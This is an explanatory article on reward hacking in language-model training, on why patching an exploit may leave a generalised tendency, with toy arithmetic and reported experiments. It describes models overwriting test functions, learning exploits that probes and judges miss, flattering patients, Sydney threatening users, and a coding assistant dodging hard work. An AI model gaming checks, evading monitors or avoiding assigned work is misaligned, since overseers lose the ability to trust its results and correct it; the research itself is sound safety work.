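# Why patching an exploited reward flaw may leave a generalised tendency in place

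## Three faults that training can leave in a model

Reward hacking is behaviour that gets a machine-learning model a high score in training without doing the task its designers intended. This is possible because the score only approximates what the designers want. When developers catch a model exploiting a flaw in the score, they usually correct the score so that it no longer rewards the exploit. The correction often ends that exploit, but it may not undo everything the model learned from the old score. Training on a faulty score can leave a broader tendency in the model, and the exploit that developers noticed may be only one expression of it.

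A reward flaw is a gap between what a training signal rewards and what its designers wanted. An exploit is behaviour that earns reward through such a gap, and a patch is a correction to the reward or the training environment that stops a known exploit from earning reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes the true objective, r*, which designers care about but cannot observe, from the proxy, r̃, which they build from human ratings, AI labels or automatic checks and use for training. The proxy is flawed whenever it ranks answers differently from r*. Early in training, r̃ and r* tend to rise together, but optimising r̃ further can then lower r*.

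### How rewards and examples shape a model

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model repeatedly attempts a task. A scoring rule called the reward gives each attempt a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Nobody tells the robot how to carry the mug; it learns a method from its scored attempts. Training can reinforce any method that scores well, so a robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible may learn to hide things under the table.

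Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate a fixed set of example answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with reinforcement learning (RL). Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. SFT minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over the example pairs, which raises the probability of the example answers. RL maximises the average of r(x, y), where r is the reward and the answers y come from the model itself. Mathematically, SFT amounts to a special case of RL in which only an exact match with the example earns a reward. In practice, a bad habit can enter SFT only through the examples, where a developer could in principle find it by reading them. Because RL trains on the model's own answers, the reward can reinforce behaviour that nobody wrote down or foresaw.

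A behaviour generalises when it appears in situations that training did not cover. All useful learning does this; a chatbot, for example, has to answer questions that were not in its training data. But training data rarely settles *how* a behaviour should generalise. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe this problem formally in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Two versions of a network, with different internal parameters, can both score well on the training data and still act differently on new data. Which version training produces depends on the network's built-in biases and partly on chance, such as the random values from which training starts.

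A developer cannot assume that a habit learned by imitation, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), will stay confined to the situations it was trained on. SFT is often said to memorise while reinforcement learning (RL) generalises, but *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces part of the evidence for this claim to short training runs, example answers of uneven quality, and small or early models.

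### Local exploits

A local exploit depends on one particular flaw and stops when that flaw no longer produces reward. Dharna and colleagues describe a clear example from the video game *Pokémon Red*. A developer named Whidden wanted an agent to explore the game's map, so he rewarded it for reaching screens that looked different enough from those it had already seen. The agent left the starting room, went outdoors and stayed in one corner of the first town, where animated water, flowers and people walking about kept producing screens that counted as new. After Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

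The obvious repair is to change the reward, but sometimes the fault lies in the training environment. Dharna and colleagues distinguish bad scoring rules, which need to be replaced, from bugs and missing constraints, which need a fix to the environment. They admit that the boundary is not always clear. In one experiment, people watched a robot claw through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth, which changed the scene and, through the judges, the reward.

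Patching one exploit can leave others open. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders at first won by grabbing a wall and running away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the arena and penalised agents for leaving it. Later the seekers learned to surf on top of boxes, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the arena's walls, both by exploiting quirks in the physics software. Patching a learned reward can also fall short. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to fix a reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences, by adding about 15,000 comparisons drawn from known exploits to its original 30,000 or so. When a model was trained against the corrected reward model, its scores on a separate test, MindEval, still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

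A new exploit after a patch is evidence of a second reward flaw, but it does not prove that the first flaw left a general tendency to cheat. Continued training tends to find whatever behaviour still earns reward, and it would do so from a fresh start too. To show that the first flaw had a lasting effect, researchers need a comparison with a model that was never trained with it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) raises a different worry about patches. If supervisors penalise only the misbehaviour they catch, the penalty also favours misbehaviour they miss. From the outside, a model that has stopped misbehaving may look the same as one that now misbehaves more subtly.

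### Proxy goals

A model can also go wrong when the reward was right. It may learn a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal during training but departs from it in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues apply the term only if the model can still do the intended task in the new situation and its behaviour there fits some other goal.

Their simplest example is a grid world in which an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields give no points, but each one destroys the next monster that attacks. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always present and collecting shields made sense. When they then ran it for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. The reward had never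 given points for shields, so it had no flaw to patch. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. The CoinRun agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which learned to run right instead of heading for the coin, is the best-known case of the same fault.

The fault is serious because the model remains competent. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order and trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and did far worse than an agent moving at random, accumulating penalties even though it could observe them.

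The obvious repair is to add training situations in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour and earn different rewards. Making the model more capable in general is no substitute. Ngo and colleagues point out that an agent which plans ahead with a biased idea of what is rewarding will pursue the wrong goal more effectively once its predictions improve. Designers also have to guess which situations to add. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurant tables before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking them during it, because its training included no pandemic. They also concede that they built many of their examples deliberately to show the fault, so the examples are not evidence of how common it is.

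### Generalised tendencies and Steinhardt's drives

A generalised tendency is a learned disposition that appears outside the situations in which training rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which a reward attached to one optional "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors about goblins, and the metaphors also became more common in answers given without that personality. Removing the reward stops training from reinforcing the disposition but does not automatically remove it, so the disposition itself needs repair.

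Read loosely, the definition also covers proxy goals, since they too appear in new situations, but they differ from the tendencies that matter here in how they arise. A proxy goal forms when the training signal is correct in every situation it covers but covers too narrow a range. The tendencies that matter here start when the signal rewards the wrong behaviour, and then spread beyond the situations where that behaviour was rewarded.

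In the blog post *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt (2023) gave an early account of how such dispositions could arise. He defines a drive as a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes a system or its surroundings towards some outcome. For example, a chatbot that states an invented fact shows an unwanted behaviour, while one that insists on the invented fact and works to convince a sceptical user shows an unwanted drive. The drive is worse because it persists and may resist attempts to correct it.

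Steinhardt expects training to limit most drives. If the training situations are varied, a drive that dominates the model's behaviour will reduce reward in many of them, and the model will learn to weaken it. He sees three ways this could fail. First, a drive may help so consistently that weakening it never increases reward; his examples are modelling the world and convincing others of the system's usefulness. Second, later fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks may remove the limits on a drive that is useful for those tasks. Third, a drive may be active so rarely in training, and so helpful when it is, that the model never learns to limit it. His example of the third is a drive to stop harmful information from spreading, which could help a model refuse bad requests in training and later lead it to threaten users. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot did threaten users who were about to reveal its instructions,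 although Steinhardt only guesses at the cause.

Steinhardt attributes unwanted drives to reward hacking and to the spread of useful sub-skills, as when a well-fed cat keeps hunting birds. So an exploit can give rise to a drive, and a model can have more than one fault at once. Suppose that raters reward a chatbot for sounding sure of itself. On questions the raters cannot check, confident invention is an exploit. On questions they can check, sounding right and being right earn the same reward, so the chatbot may learn sounding right as a proxy goal, which only harder questions would expose. If it then argues down a doubtful user in a conversation that nobody is rating, the disposition has spread as well. Better-informed raters would remove the exploit but could leave the other two faults.

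### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, thinks the word "misgeneralisation" obscures an important difference. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a 2023 post aimed partly at the paper by Ngo and colleagues, he imagines two AIs that both seem to make people happy in training. One pursues "happiness", but its concept of happiness is wrong at the extremes, and once it is powerful it locks everyone in cells and fills them with opiates. The other never pursued happiness. It had a mixture of other goals, such as acquiring energy and memory, which happened to produce pleasant behaviour in training but stopped doing so once it had more power. The first AI needs a better concept of happiness, whereas the second needs to care about one concept in particular. Saying that the second "misgeneralised" happiness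 wrongly implies that the concept was driving its behaviour. Soares adds that a smarter AI will surely *understand* what people mean by happiness, but that understanding it won't make the AI pursue it.

Some replies to the post defend the term. One commenter reads "generalisation" as a neutral description of a model that is rewarded in some situations and acts in others. On this reading, "mis" means only that the result was wrong by the programmer's standard. Another would call the opiate case misspecification, because an AI that is rewarded for happy people and produces them in a horrible way is still doing well on its training objective. A third sees no deep difference, since both AIs ended up with the wrong goal.

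The three-way division withstands this objection if it sorts faults only by what developers can check from outside: what the training signal rewarded, which situations training covered, and where the behaviour now appears. Shah and colleagues' definition is limited in the same way, since it does not require the model to represent a goal internally. Soares's point still applies to repairs. Two models could behave identically in every available test but differ internally, and broader training might then correct one while merely rebalancing the other. Developers can use the label to decide what to try first, but it cannot guarantee that the repair will work.

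### The claim to be tested

With that caution, the claim is that fixing the reward is a suitable remedy for a local exploit, and broader training for a proxy goal, but a tendency that has already generalised can remain after both.

The last part is the contentious one, and *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) offers some direct evidence for it. The researchers trained a coding model on a reward it could cheat, then switched to a correct reward once cheating was common. The share of solutions that cheated fell from 0.40 to 0.03. Yet when questioned about ready-made cheating solutions, the model recognised the flaw and explained how to exploit it about as often as before. When the researchers reopened the flaw after 80 steps of correct reward, frequent cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

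The questioning is weak evidence on its own, because an honest programmer could also explain how a cheat works. The fast return to cheating is stronger evidence, though the 164-step figure comes from a model that was new to this training, and some of the speed may reflect general practice at the tasks. Beigi and colleagues limit their findings to coding tasks with a known set of exploits. Even so, the patch looked complete by the usual measure, the rate of cheating, but left the model much quicker to cheat again.

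## How a tendency can outlast the reward that taught it

In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, cheating returned quickly on the same kind of coding task where the model had first learned it. To count as generalised, a tendency also has to appear in other tasks. Whether it survives a patch in those tasks depends on how much of what the patch changes also affects behaviour in them. A toy model illustrates this with invented numbers and does not describe any real network.

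### A toy model with one shared term

Suppose that a model faces two kinds of task, those it trains on and all others, and that in each it either exploits a flaw or makes an honest attempt. Write p for the probability that it exploits. The log-odds of exploiting are ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which 0 means 50%, −5 means 0.7% and +3 means 95%. In the toy model, these log-odds are

- a + g in the trained tasks
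- b + g in the other tasks

The terms a and b each cover what is specific to one kind of task, such as knowing how a particular test file works. The term g is shared between them, and could be a habit of looking for things a checker misses or, on one explanation of emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour that follows training on narrow bad examples), a change in the kind of character the model plays.

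The log-odds of exploiting start at −5 for both the trained tasks and the other tasks. Training on a flawed reward raises them to +3 on the trained tasks. If this rise of 8 splits equally between a, which affects only the trained tasks, and g, which affects both kinds, each gains 4. The model isn't trained on the other tasks, so their own term, b, doesn't change, but the gain in g still raises their log-odds from −5 to −1. The model now exploits in 27% of the other tasks, up from 0.7%, although nobody rewarded it for exploiting there.

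Once developers notice the exploit, they may either withdraw the flawed tasks or correct the reward and retrain until the trained tasks are back at −5. If they retrain, the outcome depends on how the correction is divided between a and g.

| Stage | Change in a | Change in g | Exploits in trained tasks | Exploits in other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After flawed training | +4 | +4 | 95% | 27% |
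| Retraining, correction split equally | −4 | −4 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Retraining, three quarters of the correction on a | −6 | −2 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Flawed tasks withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 95% if they come back | 27% |

An equal split reverses the damage completely, so a generalised tendency need not be permanent in the toy model. But a developer who tests only the trained tasks would see an exploit rate of 0.7% after either kind of retraining, even though the uneven split leaves the model about seven times as likely to exploit elsewhere as it was at the start. Withdrawing the tasks leaves the 27% rate in place, and the tendency can spread if developers reuse the model's outputs as training data.

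In general, if a share s of the original rise went into g, and a share c of the correction comes out of g, the other tasks end at −5 + 8(s − c). They return to their starting point when c equals s and stay above it when c is smaller. If c is larger, the model exploits less in other tasks than it did before the flawed training.

### Why the correction might fall elsewhere

One reason to expect full reversal is that gradient training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the outcome. Since a and g have the same effect on the sum a + g, they should rise and fall together if their step sizes are equal.

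That symmetry fails if the patch covers fewer tasks than the flaw did. Suppose the flawed reward applied to three families of coding task, each with its own a. Training on any family raises g, but each a rises only with its own family, so g gains 6 while each a gains 2. Untrained tasks rise to +1, or 73% exploits. Developers then correct the reward in one family and stop training on the other two. The corrected family returns to −5, which lowers g by 4. Untrained tasks end at −3, or 4.7%, and the two dropped families end at −1, or 27%. Plain gradient steps leave the reversal incomplete because the flaw changed g through three families and the patch through only one.

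The patch may also make the corrected tasks recognisable. If they come with a locked test file or a new warning in the prompt, the model could learn to avoid exploits when it sees one of these. The correction would then mostly change its behaviour on those tasks and do less to weaken its general tendency to exploit flaws.

Real networks do not store a and g as separate numbers, and the shares could change during training. The toy model can show which outcomes are possible, but not which is typical.

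### Group-relative training after a patch

So far the toy model has assumed that retraining brings the trained tasks all the way back to −5. Whether it does depends partly on the training algorithm. Beigi and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model produces a group of answers and the reward scores them. The algorithm then gives each answer an advantage:

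A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Another term, the KL penalty, discourages the model from moving too far from a fixed reference model.

An answer's advantage therefore depends on how its reward compares with those of other answers to the same question. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. This can happen often just after a patch. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses groups of 16. Suppose that 95% of attempts are still exploits, which now score zero, and that 35% of honest attempts succeed. Each attempt then has a 0.05 × 0.35, or 1.75%, chance of success, so about 75% of groups (0.9825 to the power of 16) contain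 no success for the algorithm to reinforce.

The remaining groups teach a good deal. When one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, while each of the fifteen failures gets about −0.26. So the correction comes in infrequent but large pushes, and its overall speed depends on the conditions at the time of the patch:

- With 64 attempts per question, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, about 32% of groups contain no success.
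- If developers apply the patch when exploits make up 40% of attempts instead of 95%, only about 2% of groups of 16 contain none.
- If honest attempts succeed 5% of the time instead of 35%, about 96% of groups contain none.

Catching an exploit early helps, as does giving the model problems it can solve. Partial credit also helps because it lets the algorithm rank failed honest attempts above exploits. Beigi and colleagues gave partial credit and switched to the correct reward when cheating was at 40%, which may help explain why cheating fell so quickly in their experiment.

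A group without a success can still change the model through the KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 maths problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. After a patch, this penalty would pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour if the reference model came from before the flawed training, but would help preserve the exploit if the reference were a copy of the exploiting model. The second case can easily arise by accident in the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, which makes the current model the new reference at the start of each round.

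*DAPO* omits the KL penalty. It also discards questions that the model answered entirely right or entirely wrong, because those groups are uninformative, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. In the example above, filling a batch would take about four times as many questions.

The difficulty predates GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that there is a limit on how much a question can contribute to the expected update in ordinary policy-gradient training. The limit shrinks with the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of the model's rewards on that question, even when the average reward is poor. This causes trouble, for example, when training is meant to reverse an existing behaviour, because nearly everything the model is likely to produce earns the same low reward.

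In Razin and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 and T5, two early language models, higher learning rates and added randomness did not solve the problem. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, did much better. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs was enough for later RL to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all the inputs. An exploiting model could similarly be trained to imitate some honest solutions before RL resumes, so that more groups contain a success, but Razin and colleagues did not test this on exploits. Imitation might restart a stalled correction, but it would not determine how the correction divides between a and g.

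### The last few per cent

The correction also weakens as exploits become rare. Suppose honest attempts always score 1 and exploits score 0. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average push on the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts that are exploits. As exploits fall from half of all attempts to one in a hundred, that push becomes about 25 times weaker.

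GRPO's division slows the fading of the push against exploits. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the algorithm's weights for pass-or-fail rewards. If a share q of attempts succeeds, each failure gets a penalty of √(q / (1 − q)), which grows as failures become rarer. As exploits fall from 50% to 1% of attempts, the penalty on each one grows about tenfold, but because they are fifty times rarer, the average push still weakens about fivefold. At 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no exploit to penalise, though those groups may still improve the model's honest problem-solving.

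The results from Beigi and colleagues fit this pattern. Cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps of the switch to the correct reward, a drop of about 2.3 in log-odds. By the end of the 80 steps it had fallen to 3%, a further drop of only about 0.7. Fading may not fully explain this, since some of the remaining 3% could be poor but genuine attempts that happened to pass the incomplete tests.

In the toy model, when the correction stalls at 3% in the trained tasks, the other tasks end up at 1.4% if the correction splits equally and at 6.8% if three quarters of it falls on a. The effects of a slow finish and an uneven split therefore add up.

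### Looking for a shared term inside models

This arithmetic doesn't show that real models have anything like g. Wu and Tang looked for internal signs of shortcut-taking in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed.

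Both models began by writing their own tests, which their solutions then failed. After about ten steps they went back to trying to solve the problems honestly, with little success. From around step 25 they returned to overwriting the tests, but this time replaced them with a line that printed a message saying all tests had passed.

A shortage of reward for honest solutions seems to have caused this rebound. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to overwriting the tests, although the weaker Llama model did. When the researchers capped how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models returned to overwriting sooner under lower caps. The experiment suggests that honest success has to be common enough to compete with an exploit, which fits the GRPO arithmetic. It does not show that a tendency outlasts its reward, because overwriting the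 tests could earn full marks throughout.

To study the models' internal activity, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. In one pair, a worker is measured on closed support tickets. The worker closes them without fixing anything in one sentence and fixes the underlying problem in the other. They subtracted the model's average internal activity on the honest sentences from its average on the shortcut sentences. This gave a "shortcut direction", which they could compare across versions of the model and use to score its attempts at coding problems.

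RL barely changed this direction. Its cosine similarity with the original stayed at 0.99 or above, where 1 means identical, whether or not the model had been able to overwrite the tests. But as overwriting became more common, the models' attempts scored higher along the direction. The score also separated hacking attempts from other attempts with an AUC of 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Comparison directions for wordiness, formality and code style had AUCs of only 51 to 57.

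These models already represented shortcut-taking in a general form before RL, and hacking in code engaged that representation. A shared g would need a representation like this, but the direction is not itself g. Cosine similarity measures which way a direction points, not how strongly the model's activity moves along it in a new task or how much that movement affects what the model does. RL could leave the direction unchanged and merely teach the model to use it on coding problems, which in the toy model would be a change in a. Wu and Tang measured hacking only on the LeetCode problems. They ran two other coding benchmarks without access to the tests, so those results cannot show whether hacking had spread.

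They then used the direction to reduce hacking, by cutting the reward for attempts that scored above their group's average along it. With the more effective version of this penalty, Phi-4-mini hacked in 25% of test problems, compared with almost 100% without it, and Llama hacked in 15%, compared with 79%. This makes it more likely that the direction tracks something relevant to hacking. But when the penalty instead came from another language model, which was asked whether an attempt looked like hacking, the rates were 32% for Phi-4-mini and 24% for Llama. Much of the benefit therefore did not require access to the model's internals. Both penalties were applied while the models were learning to hack, and neither was tested as a repair afterwards.

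### Behaviour that carries over

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives a behavioural account of how local exploits turn into "portable proxy optimization", in which a model learns to pursue whatever an evaluator rewards most reliably and carries that habit into new tasks, formats and evaluators. One of its main examples is work by Denison and colleagues, who trained assistants in a series of environments that became progressively easier to abuse. Success at milder gaming made the models more likely to tamper with their reward later, and some did so without any training on tampering. In terms of the toy model, training that raised a + g also raised b + g.

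The survey also covers a finding by Coste and colleagues that combining several reward models substantially reduced over-optimisation, which suggests that part of the problem was local to the quirks of individual evaluators. The survey says only that exploits "can" broaden in this way, and it reports no experiment of its own. Its examples of transfer are better evidence that flawed training can raise g than that a later correction fails to lower it.

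Beigi and colleagues come closer to answering the second question, though only within coding. In another part of their experiment, they closed two of the three exploits available to a model that was already cheating. The remaining exploit then accounted for 85–91% of all cheating in each version of the test. When questioned, the model got better at explaining the open exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more. The exploits seem to share a skill, although continued training on the open exploit also rewarded the change.

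The same researchers tested successive versions of the model with questions unrelated to coding. Versions that were better at explaining exploits also gave more misaligned answers, and a straight-line fit accounted for 77% of the variation. Both measures rose during training, so the correlation could reflect a common trend, although the ability to explain exploits began to rise about 45 steps earlier. To find out how correcting the reward affects the non-coding answers, researchers would have to repeat the questions after the patch.

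## A coding-test exploit and the reward fixes tried on it

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared several ways of dealing with a reward flaw in a small coding experiment where they could turn the flaw on or off. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, programming problems from the website LeetCode, and the flaw was in the grading. The first round, published in December 2025, used three training runs for each fix, and the follow-up used ten. Some fixes that looked dependable in the first round failed in the second.

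### The exploit

Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for being usable Python code. But if the program defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the grader's. A program whose version checked nothing, or printed the test values without comparing them with anything, earned full marks. The prompts did not mention this possibility.

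Before training, the model exploited the flaw or attempted to in 0.09% of its answers. When the flaw was left open during training, the model discovered it in every run of the first round, usually within 80 to 100 steps. By the end, 79% of answers to test problems were wrong programs that passed only because they replaced the tests. Another 14% were correct programs that also replaced the tests. The test prompts used different function names, such as verify_answer(), and the model replaced those functions too, so it had not simply memorised the name run_tests(). When the researchers closed the flaw before training, the rate of exploiting stayed at about 0% and the model became better at programming.

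### Penalties and screening

Developers can close a flaw only if they know where it is. The other fixes left this flaw open and relied on a monitor that flags suspected exploits during training. A penalty subtracts points from flagged attempts, while screening discards them so they don't affect the model.

The researchers began with a perfect monitor, which used true labels of which attempts were exploits. The penalty kept exploiting at about 0%, and screening kept it to 0.9%. To the researchers' surprise, both groups of models solved more problems than models trained with the flaw closed. Screening probably did slightly worse because it discarded only full exploits. Programs that solved the problem but also replaced the tests stayed in the training data, and they became more common.

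Developers don't normally have a perfect monitor, so the researchers also tried two realistic ones: a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a judge, another language model that reads the answer. With the probe, exploiting took over in none of the three penalty runs and one of the three screening runs. Penalties based on the judge also kept exploiting low, but screening with it failed in two of three runs. Models trained with the judge learned much less programming than those trained with the probe.

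In the second round, when a probe or judge applied the penalty, most runs ended with the model exploiting the tests. Models trained with the judge solved only slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Models learned to write exploits that the monitors missed. Simulated monitors that made mistakes at random did at least as well as the real ones, although they were no more accurate.

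The two rounds contradict each other less than they appear to, because the first probe was trained on examples of this exploit, while the standard probe in the second round was trained on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on examples of the exploit, it again suppressed the exploit. Training the most effective probes therefore required knowledge that would also have let developers fix the flaw.

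Better monitor design helped in two other tasks. In a medical chat task, the model got half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. With a more sensitive monitor, easier questions, and either a stronger judge or screening by a probe, this flattery fell to the level of a model trained without the flaw. In a biography-writing task, the redesigned judge stopped the model from padding its answers with invented facts, but the redesigned probe barely helped. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring cannot replace careful environment design.

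### Why correct answers have to earn reward

A penalty works when exploiting earns less, on average, than trying to solve the problem. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of exploits, wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, and deducts 3 points from everything it flags. An exploit earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it, an average of 0.8. An honest attempt averages 3.2 points if the program is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. At a success rate of 35%, honest attempts average 1.25 points, compared with 0.8 for exploits.

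The break-even point is a success rate of 20%, below which exploiting earns more despite the penalty. At the start of training, the model's average success rate on the training problems was 20%. In the first round, one of the three runs with a 90%-accurate monitor ended in exploiting. A penalty of 4 points would bring the average exploit down to −0.1, below a failed honest attempt, but it would also increase the penalty on honest attempts that the monitor flagged by mistake.

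Easier problems reduced exploiting even without a monitor. On a training set where the model initially solved 49% of the problems, it took up the exploit in six of ten runs, compared with all ten on the standard set. Across the monitored and unmonitored runs, exploiting also began about 70 steps later on the easier problems. An undetected exploit still earned full marks, so the easier problems probably helped by letting training reinforce many honest answers before the model came across the exploit, rather than by making the exploit less rewarding.

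Closing the flaw works in this experiment because the exploit depends on one feature of the environment, the replaceable test function. Once the model can't replace that function, correct programs still earn full marks, so it can learn to write those instead.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed, then drop that instruction when people use the model. The flaw isn't patched, so exploits still earn reward. Developers hope that a model that exploits because the prompt permits it will learn less of a tendency to exploit without permission. In the toy model of the previous section, most of the rise would go into a term tied to the instruction, and the shared term g would barely change.

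Instructions in the prompt protected Qwen3-4B only inconsistently in the first round of the LeetCode experiment. Some prompts told the model that its sole objective was to pass the tests, and others described the flaw. After the researchers removed the instruction, some models rarely exploited the flaw and others did so almost all the time. The prompt that combined both messages protected best, but it also reduced programming performance the most.

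*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a much clearer result on arithmetic puzzles. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, exploited a flaw in nearly 100% of training attempts when the prompt described it, and almost never once the prompt no longer did. But developers can describe a flaw only after they have found it, and by then they could usually fix it instead.

Permission to reward hack may also need to be in the prompt itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a model could learn it beforehand from about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when the model then trained on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and ways to cheat them. Even with permission in the prompt, the unwanted behaviour may return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction.

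### Revising the reward and repairing the environment

Developers can try to fix an exploit by revising the reward, for example by penalising a program for replacing its tests, or by repairing the environment, for example by moving the tests out of the program's reach. Dharna and colleagues document both kinds of fix. Whidden revised the reward in *Pokémon Red* by raising the novelty threshold. In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, researchers were training agents to fight small battles. The agents' rewards rose as expected, but the agents had learned to leave the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought quite well. The researchers repaired the environment by changing the boundary rules so that the built-in AI no longer intervened.

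The researchers could instead have revised the reward by penalising agents for the handover. But a penalty depends on detecting the exploit and can push a model towards a different one, while a good environment repair works without detection. Wu and Tang, who used a similar test-overwriting flaw to study models' internal activity, acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than their own remedy.

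Developers of large models combine isolated grading with checks for exploits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading each submission in a separate environment, so that changes the model made while working could not affect the tests. A judge then examined the submissions that passed, and those it classified as exploits earned no reward. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), developers used a dedicated "hack agent" to search the training environments for weaknesses.

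An environment repair fails if it leaves open another route to the same reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes merged during a single training run. Some coding tasks had exposed the correct solution in the project's version history, so the developers removed it. In one later audit, the model fetched the project or the solution from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions on those tasks. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

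The team's advice is to "close the property, not the symptom". In another task, agents had to write a C compiler, and one agent stored the correct outputs for the known test programs in a table. The environment already renamed variables and changed the spacing in those programs to catch this trick, but the table still matched all 518 altered versions. The agent scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Rewriting the programs more thoroughly defeated that table, but the complete fix is to generate new test programs each time.

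*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated systems of rules, including one for drug patents. The researchers patched loopholes during 100 rounds of training. The highest scores came early, but new loopholes kept appearing, partly because many patches blocked an exploit's wording but left its mechanism intact.

### Preventing an exploit and removing one

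The LeetCode experiment tested whether each fix could prevent a model from learning the exploit, since every run started with a model that almost never exploited the flaw. The researchers did not take a model that was exploiting 79% of the time, close the flaw and continue training, so they did not test whether a fix can change a model that has already learned the exploit.

That would be a harder test. With the flaw closed, a program that tried to replace the tests would earn 0.5 points if it was wrong, the same as a wrong program that left them alone, but would still earn 3.5 if it was correct. Correct programs that tried to replace the tests made up 14% of the trained model's answers, while at most 7% could have been correct without a replacement attempt. Most of the correct answers available for retraining would therefore include the useless attempt, and the corrected reward would do little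 to discourage it. Penalising the attempt itself would address this.

Few published runs test removal. The clearest is by Beigi and colleagues, in which cheating nearly disappeared but returned quickly when the flaw reopened. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor describe two cases from Composer, a coding assistant that the company updates as often as every five hours using feedback from real users. The training system at first discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as failures.

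Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking users to clarify their requests, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. The share of replies with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward, and then stabilised. Cursor made both fixes after the model had learned the exploits, so they are cases of removing learned behaviour. But Jackson and colleagues don't report how often broken calls occurred before and after the fix, or whether Composer still avoided difficult work in other ways.

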